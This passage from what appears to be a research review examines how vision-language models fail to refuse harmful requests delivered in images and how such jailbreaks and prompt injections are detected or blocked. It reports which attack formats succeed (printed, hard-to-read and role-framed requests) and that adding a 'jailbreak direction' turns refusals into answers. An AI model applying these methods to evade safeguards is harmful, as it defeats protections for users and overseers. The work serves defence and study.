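Models probably recognise harm in pictures only weakly, but they can't be missing it entirely, because ablating neurons found with typed requests also reduces refusal of harmful pictures in most of the models tested.

### A later and weaker refusal signal

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, followed the refusal signal from layer to layer. They applied the logit lens at the last input token and measured how closely the resulting vocabulary scores matched a list of 20 words and word fragments, including "sorry", "unfortunately" and "illegal":

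F = cos(scores, r)

where r is 1 for each listed entry and 0 for all others.

Direct harmful requests produced a strong signal, with or without a related picture. Indirect versions produced a weaker signal that peaked in later layers, and later still when the request came with a generated picture. Attacks succeeded more often when the signal peaked later. Jiang and colleagues suggest that combining the picture with the text takes extra processing, which delays the response to harm.

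But adding a picture to a direct request did not suppress the signal. The delay seems to arise when the model has to work out the request from indirect wording or from the image. The delayed signal was also weaker, as one would expect if the model only partly recognised the harm.

The signal detects harmful requests well on older models. Jiang and colleagues summed it over the most informative layers and scored how well the total separated harmful from harmless inputs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

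| Model | Typed FigStep requests | FigStep requests in images | MM-SafetyBench | Average over four tests | Best rival method, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.997 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
| CogVLM | 0.962 | 0.823 | 0.991 | 0.903 | 0.776 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.910 | 0.826 | 0.721 |

The MM-SafetyBench scores may reflect differences between the two datasets rather than harm, because the harmless inputs again came from MM-Vet. If the detector did pick up harm, then the harm was visible inside the model before it started to answer, which counts against the explanation that the model fails to recognise it.

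The FigStep results are more informative. Half of the harmless inputs in the typed test had the same step-by-step format as the harmful ones, which should have made that test harder than the image test, where the harmless inputs were MM-Vet questions. All three models still scored lower on the image test, so a request printed in an image probably produces a weaker signal than a typed one.

The informative layers in LLaVA-1.6-7B were 16 to 29 of 32. Without them, detection of FigStep images fell to 0.502, no better than guessing. These layers also seem to affect the model's behaviour. Increasing their weights by 10% raised the number of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused from 33 to 47.

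Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Scene States*, applied the same measure to newer models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. They point out that the measure shows how closely a hidden state matches a vocabulary of refusal and risk, not how likely the model is to refuse. For example, a model might be about to write "dangerous" in a helpful answer. They also measured the signal while the models were answering. When they made every answer begin with the same words, the differences between kinds of harmful input changed in size and sometimes reversed. A weak signal can therefore partly reflect what the model is writing.

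### Text that is legible but hard to read

If a model recognises harm only after it has worked out the words, text that is harder to read should delay recognition further. Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, compared typed harmful requests with the same requests in hard-to-read images that the models could still mostly transcribe. Attacks succeeded more often with the images in all ten models. The success rate rose from 12.7% to 32.5% in GPT-4.1 and from 0% to 42.9% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the two models transcribed about 85% and 92% of the characters correctly.

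These figures come from the images that worked best against each model, and all the requests had a role-play framing. Without the framing, the effect was much smaller. Attack success on Qwen3-VL was 3.1% when the text was clear and 11.7% when it was hard to read.

The most direct evidence for late recognition comes from Song and colleagues. They trained a probe at each layer on 120 harmful and 120 harmless typed texts, then applied the probes to images of harmful requests. In early layers, the probes classified clearly printed requests as harmful but hard-to-read ones as harmless. They classified the hard-to-read requests as harmful only in deeper layers. Because the early-layer probes worked on images of clear print, their failure on hard-to-read text can't be due only to applying text-trained probes to images.

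The paper defines the hidden state as the one at the last token of the model's response, which weakens its finding. If the researchers did record the hidden state there, the probes could have been detecting whether the model refused or gave a harmful answer, rather than how quickly it recognised the harmful request. Recording at the last token of the input would avoid this problem.

Song and colleagues propose that deciphering hard-to-read text uses up resources the model needs to check for harm, which they call cognitive overload. They ruled out one version of this idea by giving the hard-to-read images as many visual tokens as the clear ones, after which attack success stayed high. But a layer does the same amount of computation whether the letters are clear or blurred, so the idea needs a more specific mechanism, which the probes do not provide.

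They also had the models transcribe the text, judge whether it was harmful, and only then respond. Attack success on Qwen3-VL fell from about 67% to 4%, and the models refused none of 300 harmless document questions. Late recognition would explain this result, because a transcription turns the request into text tokens that every layer can process from the start. But the prompt also told the models to refuse harmful requests, which might help whichever explanation is correct. Asking for a transcription without the safety check would separate the effect of transcribing from the effect of that instruction.

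### Does visual content resemble text only in late layers?

Late recognition might be part of a more general delay. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied why models do better on text than on images that contain the same information. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B five kinds of task in both text and image form, such as counting objects in a list or in a picture.

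For each task, the researchers identified the attention heads and MLP neurons that mattered most for the text form and for the image form. The two sets shared only 18% of their components on average. Components that processed the question or produced the answer could still replace their counterparts from the other form with little loss, but those that processed the picture or the list could not, so the important difference was in how the models processed the content itself.

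Nikankin and colleagues then compared each visual token with the tokens of the matching text at the same layer. The similarity increased slowly with depth and peaked in late layers, after the model had passed much of the information to later positions.

To test whether this delay matters, they ran each image through the model, saved the hidden states of its visual tokens at a late layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. This form of activation patching, called back-patching, raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text. Accuracy rose by 2.1 to 17.8 points for judging the mood of a scene, but by at most 2.4 points for recalling facts about a pictured person or landmark.

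Back-patching also makes the model process the image more, which could itself improve the results. To check this, the researchers back-patched the text versions too, and the gains were smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. The extra processing therefore probably explains some of the improvement, but not all.

Visual content may be present from the start even though similarity rises slowly, but in a form that the early layers can't use the way they use typed words. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input match words from the middle layers, and comparing tokens only at the same layer misses this match.

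None of the five tasks involved refusal. To test late recognition directly, researchers could back-patch the visual tokens of harmful images and see whether the model refused more often, with harmless images as a control. They could expect an effect especially with printed requests, because the heads that copy words from an image are mostly past the middle of the model.

### Can a model recognise harm and still answer?

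Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that studies with the harm in the image don't distinguish whether a model answers because the image weakened its refusal or because the typed words were vague. They therefore kept the typed words harmful and added images. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, using 7,290 harmful inputs and 3,000 harmless ones.

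The hidden states at the last input token formed three groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. In LLaVA-1.5, the direction of greatest variance separated harmless from harmful requests, and the direction of second-greatest variance separated refused harmful requests from answered ones. Linear probes distinguished the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and late layers. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings, for example that an activity was illegal. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models recognised the harm but did not refuse.

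These observations are weaker evidence than they seem. The last input token determines the first word of the answer, so its late-layer hidden state has to differ between "I'm sorry" and the start of a harmful answer, whatever the explanation for the refusal. The separation between answered harmful requests and harmless ones is more relevant, but the harmless ones came from LLaVA's training data and covered everyday subjects, so the probes may have detected the topic rather than harm. Harmless requests on the same topics, such as how banks spot forged cheques, would be a better comparison.

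The warnings have a similar problem. The researchers looked for phrases such as "illegal" and "unethical", as well as "please note that" and "it is important to note", which are common in ordinary advice. In their full example, the explicit warning comes at the end. By then the model can attend to the harmful text it has written, so the warning doesn't show that it recognised the harm before it started writing.

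### The jailbreak direction

Wei and colleagues have better evidence from interventions. They define a jailbreak direction as the difference between the averages for answered and refused harmful requests, scaled to length 1:

d = (mean of answered − mean of refused) ÷ length of that difference

They then measure how far an image moves a request along this direction, compared with the same typed request without an image:

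s = (h_image − h_text) · d

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and d is (1, 0). A typed request gives the hidden state (1, 5), and adding an image changes it to (4, 9). The image moves the hidden state by (3, 4), and s is 3, the part of the movement along d.

Their defence, JRS-Rem, removes that part:

h_new = h_image − s d

In the example, the result is (1, 9). The correction removes the image's effect on the first number but not on the second. JRS-Rem makes this correction only when s is more than 0.2 times the length of the whole movement. Here the length is 5 and the ratio is 0.6, so the correction applies.

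JRS-Rem reduced attack success on LLaVA-1.5 from 84.9% to 12.4% for HADES requests paired with harmful pictures and printed key words. Removing half of the shift reduced it to 46.2%, while removing an equal amount along a random direction left it at 84.2%. Adding the jailbreak direction was also enough to turn most of the refusals tested into answers. When the researchers added it to harmful requests that the model had refused, the model answered 68% to 80% of them across the three strengths tried, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction.

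JRS-Rem reduced ordinary performance only slightly. LLaVA-1.5's scores did not change on two of three general tests, and its score on the third, MM-Vet, fell from 32.1 to 31.6. Another method, which subtracts the whole change that a blank image causes, cut the score on one of these tests from 1,755 to 680. Attacks succeeded at most 14% of the time when the image was optimised with full knowledge of JRS-Rem, compared with 12% when it was optimised without that knowledge.

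Because outcomes define the two groups, the direction could reflect topic. If a model refuses requests about violence and answers those about money, the difference between the group averages would partly reflect those subjects. Wei and colleagues tested this by computing the direction from one category of harm and using it on the other four. Average attack success was within 1.8 points of the original result. They also paired each typed request with five different pictures. Topic can't explain differences between these pictures, since the request was the same, yet the pictures more closely related to the request produced larger shifts and more harmful answers.

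But a direction that changes refusal does not show that the model recognised harm. The jailbreak direction is essentially a refusal direction with the sign reversed, computed from harmful inputs with images. If a model failed to recognise the harm, its hidden states would also move away from refusal, and pushing them back could still restore refusal. The interventions identify where refusal fails, but the argument that images block refusal still depends on the three groups and the warnings.

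JRS-Rem may also do more than undo the image's effect. Zou and colleagues, using a keyword judge, found 49.2% attack success on LLaVA-1.5 for MM-SafetyBench's typed questions without any image. Wei and colleagues report 11.7% on MM-SafetyBench with an image and JRS-Rem. The judges may explain part of the difference, but a method that only restored the model's text-only behaviour should not make it much safer than it was without images.

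JRS-Rem may make the model more likely to refuse in general. The tests of ordinary performance would barely detect this, because their questions are nothing like the ones a model would refuse. Harmless requests that sound risky would be a better test.

### One explanation for typed harm and another for pictured harm?

ShiftDC and JRS-Rem both move an input with an image back to its text-only position along one direction, in nearly the same way. ShiftDC uses the direction from harmful to harmless typed inputs and compares the image with a caption, while JRS-Rem uses the direction from refused to answered requests and compares the image with no image. Wei and colleagues tested both on MM-SafetyBench, and the table gives attack success in percent.

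| Model | Harm in typed text: no defence | ShiftDC | JRS-Rem | Harm only in image: no defence | ShiftDC | JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.4 | 45.7 | 11.7 | 67.2 | 38.3 | 19.1 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 73.1 | 16.6 | 5.1 | 62.3 | 28.1 | 12.9 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 73.1 | 42.5 | 5.7 | 47.7 | 29.6 | 12.6 |

JRS-Rem also did better than ShiftDC in the right half of the table. One might expect the opposite if models complied with pictured harm only because they failed to recognise it. The result may mean that refusal is also blocked when the harm is in the image, or just that JRS-Rem pushes harder towards refusal.

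JRS-Rem's success with pictured harm is also odd because, without the image, a typed request such as "How do I do this?" contains nothing to refuse. Returning to the position of the text alone should therefore not produce a safety refusal. But a model given only that question may reply that it can't tell what the user means. JRS-Rem may sometimes produce that kind of reply, which would count as safe.

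The explanations are compatible because they apply to different requests. When the harm is in the typed words, the model can recognise it whatever the image shows, but researchers still have to explain why it doesn't refuse. Recognition can be weak or late when the harm is in the image. To compare the explanations fairly, researchers would need to probe every layer of one model while giving it the same harmful requests as text and as images, along with harmless requests on the same topics in both forms.

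That model should also be recent. The main evidence for unrecognised harm and for blocked refusal comes from models released in 2023 and early 2024, and Wei and colleagues found that newer Qwen models answer far fewer requests whose typed words are harmful. LLaVA-1.5 answered 84.9% of the HADES requests, while attacks using the same requests succeeded 2.4% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B before any defence was added. Zeng and colleagues tested the same Qwen model and found that attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time with typed harmful requests and a blank image, 5.7% with harmful pictures and 12.6% with FigStep's printed requests. If other recent models follow this pattern, most of the failures left to explain will be ones where the harm reaches the model through the image.

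## Can image-borne instructions be detected or blocked inside the model?

If an image influences a model through particular layers or tokens, researchers should be able to detect the influence by monitoring them and block it by changing them. A defence aimed at specific layers or tokens therefore also tests whether the influence passes through them. The evidence is most convincing when the defence works there and fails when applied elsewhere, and less convincing when the defence could be making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

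### Detecting attacks from hidden states

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) introduces a detector that runs before the model writes anything. It looks for jailbreaks, which seek harmful answers, and prompt injections, which try to override a user's or developer's instructions.

They stored the hidden states that about 65,000 labelled inputs, some typed and some with images, produced at the last input token. To score a new input, SALLIE finds the most similar stored states at each layer in a chosen range and checks how many came from attacks:

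score = average over layers of (neighbours that are attacks ÷ all neighbours)

Suppose SALLIE uses five neighbours at each of two layers, and four are attacks at one layer and two at the other. The score is (0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.6. SALLIE flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. Azov and colleagues chose the layers and thresholds on separate validation data, allowing false alarms on at most 0.1% of harmless inputs. The table shows the results on new data.

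| Model | Layers used, typed / pictured | Typed attacks caught | False alarms, typed | Pictured attacks caught | False alarms, pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | First half / second half | 76.8% | 6.0% | 70.7% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | First half / second quarter | 65.7% | 0.5% | 100% | 10.7% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | Second half / last quarter | 39.9% | 0.2% | 28.2% | 0% |

The best layers differ between models, and the choice may not matter much. When Azov and colleagues switched from the second quarter of Phi-3.5's layers to the last three quarters, with a new threshold and other settings shared across models, SALLIE caught 97.5% of the pictured attacks with no false alarms, making 16 mistakes instead of 49. A probe's success at a given depth shows only that the information is available there.

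Gemma-3's results also varied with the type of attack. SALLIE caught 99% of the injections in one collection of screenshots but missed all 140 that the researchers had rendered as plain typed pages. When they averaged the hidden states over all input positions instead of using only the last position, SALLIE caught 76% of those 140. Gemma-3's hidden states evidently contained information about these injections that the detector could not use from the last position alone.

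Some detections may reflect the format of the inputs, because the harmless pictures came from general collections of questions about images and differed from the attacks in more than intent. A competing detector given only the typed words beside each picture caught all the pictured jailbreaks and 91% of the pictured injections, though it also flagged 53% of the harmless inputs. The typed words alone therefore helped distinguish attacks from harmless inputs. A better control would be harmless text rendered in the same layouts, with the same typed words.

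HiddenDetect, which checks the hidden states for refusal vocabulary, caught none of the 200 pictured jailbreaks in this test with an equally strict threshold. GPT-4.1 Mini, which judged the inputs directly, missed 33% of the pictured jailbreaks and 23% of the pictured injections.

### Turning down visual tokens

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, tried to block an image's influence by scaling down some of its visual tokens. (They are not the group behind HiddenDetect.) Their method, DTR, multiplies each visual token by its own weight between 0 and 1. It chooses the weights by reducing

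loss = h(α) · d + λ × length of (h(α) − h)

Here h is the original hidden state at the last input token, h(α) is the same state after reweighting, and d points from harmful typed requests towards harmless ones. The first term rewards weights that make the model represent the input as more harmful, and the second penalises changing the hidden state too much.

For example, suppose h · d is 5 and λ is 0.1. Turning down some tokens might move the hidden state by 4 and lower h · d to 2. The loss would fall from 5 to 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4, so DTR would turn those tokens down. If the same movement lowered h · d only to 4.9, the loss would rise to 5.3, and DTR would not turn those tokens down. Jiang and colleagues expect ordinary inputs to be like the second case, because turning down their tokens should not reveal a harmful request.

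DTR reduced attack success on LLaVA-Llama-2-7B from 72.7% to 3.6% for MM-SafetyBench requests with printed key phrases, and from 56.9% to 15.9% for HADES requests that combined harmful pictures, printed words and pixel changes. It also reduced success from 27.7% to 3.6% for attack prompts with a blank image, which contains no harmful content to remove. Changing the visual tokens can therefore restore refusal, but without a text-only rate we can't tell whether DTR only undid the blank image's effect or made the model stricter than it is with text alone.

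A further test suggests that visual tokens differ in their effects. When Jiang and colleagues suppressed tokens that DTR had given low weights, the model refused more often. When they suppressed tokens with high weights, it often gave a harmless answer instead of refusing, presumably because it had lost the content of the request. The increase in refusals partly follows from DTR's design, which gives low weights to tokens because turning them down moves the model towards refusal.

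The method was not very sensitive to the layer where the researchers applied it. On the HADES requests, attack success was 27.6% at layer 1, 15.9% at layer 14 and 18.1% at layer 28, all far below the rate without the defense.

The defense weakened some skills that depend on fine visual detail. On MM-Vet, the model's reading score fell from 33.4 to 30.6 and its mathematics score from 29.2 to 23.8, while its object recognition score stayed at 50.3. The defense also raised the average time per harmless question from 3.65 to 4.01 seconds.

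### Searching for unsafe channels

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that matter most for safety and then intervened there. To find these layers, they blocked a few at a time in two models and measured attack success. Attack success rose most when they blocked layers 12 to 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layers 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision.

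They describe these layers as containing pathways for unsafe behaviour. But if attacks succeed more often when a layer is missing, that layer probably helped the model resist them. Within the layers, bypassing the MLPs raised attack success more than making attention uniform. This comparison is uneven because bypassing an MLP removes its whole contribution, while uniform attention still passes on an average of the earlier tokens.

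Their defence, CARE, removes directions from the MLP outputs in these layers. For each candidate direction, the researchers calculate

ratio = variance of attack activations ÷ variance of harmless activations

CARE projects out the 256 directions with the highest ratio of variance in attack activations to variance in harmless ones, and puts back part of a harmless activation. It does this separately with directions found on image tokens and on text tokens, then combines the results. The table shows attack success on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percent.

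| Directions removed | JailbreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 36.3 | 61.1 |
| From text tokens | 10.7 | 26.7 | 46.1 |
| From image tokens | 14.3 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| From both | 6.6 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Random control | 22.3 | 36.1 | 64.4 |

The random control had no benefit, so the choice of directions matters. Directions from image tokens also worked much better against adversarial images than directions from text tokens did. This fits other evidence that pixel changes and typed words act through partly different features.

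It is less clear that these directions represent harm. The attack images included adversarial images and FigStep's printed requests, while the harmless ones were everyday photographs from COCO, so a direction that encodes unusual pixel patterns or printed text could have a high ratio. Adding documents and posters to the harmless images would help separate text from harm. In the supplement to *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, adding 500 photographs from another collection raised CARE's MM-Vet score from 61.4% to 63.8%, so the choice of harmless images affects what the method removes.

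The test of location only weakly supports the localisation that Fu and colleagues say it confirms. In Qwen2.5-VL, CARE worked almost as well in the early layers as in the middle ones. Attack success averaged 11.5% with CARE in layers 10 to 18, 12.1% in layers 1 to 9 and 13.8% in layers 19 to 26. The gap between early and middle layers was larger in LLaVA-OneVision, where attack success averaged 21.7% with CARE in the middle layers, 26.8% in the early ones and 23.8% in the late ones.

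CARE lowered MM-Vet scores by about 6% in Qwen2.5-VL and 3% in LLaVA-OneVision. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless but risky-sounding OR-Bench requests from 15.1% to 21.9%, so some of its success may come from a lower refusal threshold.

### Transcribing the image before answering

A much simpler defence is to tell the model to transcribe the image, judge the transcript and only then answer, without changing its hidden states. This turns the printed words into text tokens, which the model's safety training covers best. In tests by Song and colleagues, it stopped nearly all attacks that used hard-to-read text on Qwen3-VL without making the model refuse harmless document questions.

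Answers to those document questions also improved. Qwen3-VL's score rose from 0.39 to 0.55 and GPT-4.1's from 0.21 to 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answer. The main drawback is that the models wrote about twice as much. Song and colleagues present the prompt as a remedy for hard-to-read text rather than a general safety system.

Results from two reasoning models, R1-OneVision and LLaVA-CoT, support that caution. Yousaf and colleagues tried five safety prompts with FigStep requests. One prompt told the model to transcribe the image, state what the user was asking for, decide whether an answer could help someone cause harm, and refuse if so. Attack success stayed above 20% on both models with every prompt, including this one.

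The two studies used different models and attacks, either of which could explain the difference. Another possible reason is that a model may recognise harm in its reasoning and still answer. Yousaf and colleagues found signs of this when they trained LLaVA-CoT on examples it had generated itself. Guiding only the reasoning in those examples reduced average attack success from 58.1% to 29.9%. Guiding the final decision as well reduced it to 1.7%. Separate software could block the answer whenever the transcript is judged harmful, so that the system doesn't rely on the model to follow its own verdict.

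Both prompts check whether the text is harmful, but many injected commands are harmless in themselves. An instruction to reply in French would pass even if the user had asked only for a summary.

### A command is an attack only relative to the request

Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, tested whether guardrail models, which check what a web agent sees before it acts, can make this distinction. If a page contains the line "Add the protection plan to your basket", the agent should follow it when the user asked to buy the plan, but not when the user asked only for the price of a camera.

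Their benchmark has 9,954 pairs of a user instruction and a screenshot of a real website with added text. The added text conflicted with the instruction in 62% of pairs and agreed with it or was unrelated in the rest. The researchers used similar styles for all three kinds of text so that models couldn't identify the conflicting text by its appearance. They tested whether six models could detect text on the page that conflicted with the instruction and mark its location.

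The table's ranking score measures how well a model's ratings place attacks above other cases, and guessing would be expected to score 0.62. An attack counts as caught and located if the model flagged it and the model's box overlapped enough with the injected text. The last two columns show how often the model withdrew a correct warning after the researchers changed either the instruction or the injected text so that the two agreed.

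| Model | Ranking score | Attacks caught and located | Warning withdrawn, instruction changed | Warning withdrawn, page text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.886 | 64.0% | 99.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.769 | 45.3% | 58.7% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.752 | 42.6% | 55.2% | 60.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.751 | 4.7% | 29.9% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.726 | 1.8% | 52.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.709 | 20.1% | 89.8% | 46.3% |

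Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout detected attacks almost equally well, but Qwen was nine times as likely to both detect an attack and draw a box around the right text. A model can therefore detect an attack but put the box in the wrong place, which does not prove that it missed the command. Llama-4-Scout quoted the injected text correctly 91.3% of the time, so much of its problem was in giving coordinates.

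Qwen3-VL-32B located text well, but changing the user's instruction revealed a more serious failure. In 41% of cases, the model kept its warning even after the instruction was rewritten to endorse the command the model had quoted. It was apparently responding to something that looked like an injection rather than to a conflict with the user's request.

Lee and Choi then had the models reduce the quoted text to a single command and compare it with the instruction in a separate step, without the image. Llama-4-Scout then withdrew its warning in 91.2% of cases after the instruction changed, up from 29.9%. It had previously read the command but not compared it properly with the instruction. Gemma-3-27B's rate fell from 52.9% to 27.0%, probably because it quoted the right text only 42.5% of the time.

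### The same pathway carries legitimate text

A model has to read an injected command before it can tell whether the user would want it followed. Blocking the pathway for printed words stops the command, but it also stops the model from reading an invoice or a list of edits the user wants applied. Ablating typographic heads in the vision encoder and removing the text-reading subspace from the language model both have this problem. DTR's losses on reading and mathematics may be a milder form of the same problem.

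MARS and JRS-Rem intervene later, on the features that produce refusal, so they can leave the model's ability to read text in images largely intact. But they are designed for harmful requests, and a command to click the wrong link may not involve refusal. A defence against such commands would need to act on whatever makes the model treat printed text as an instruction, which researchers have not yet located.

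Lee and Choi's matched screenshots could help test what SALLIE detects. If SALLIE gave similar scores to a conflicting command and a compatible one in the same place and style, it would be detecting the look of an injection. If the scores differed, researchers could use activation patching to find where the model represents the conflict.

### Tests against attackers who adapt

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Wei and colleagues tested JRS-Rem against such an attacker and found that it remained almost as effective. In a similar test of DTR, the attacker knew the full method and optimised images so that reweighting would have little to correct. On 50 HADES requests, the attack's success rate rose from 12% to 18% with DTR, an increase of three requests, and from 32% to 68% without it.

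Both tests adapted only the pixels of an image, so they do not show how well the defences would work against an attacker who reworded or rearranged the printed text.

The evidence for the other defences is weaker. Fu and colleagues tested CARE against stronger pixel optimisers, and attack success stayed below 15% on both models, but they do not describe these attacks as optimised against CARE itself. Azov and colleagues tested SALLIE on attack collections and a rendering style absent from its training data, which measures how well the detector generalises but not whether an attacker could deliberately lower its score. Yousaf and colleagues say they did not test their trained models against adaptive attacks.
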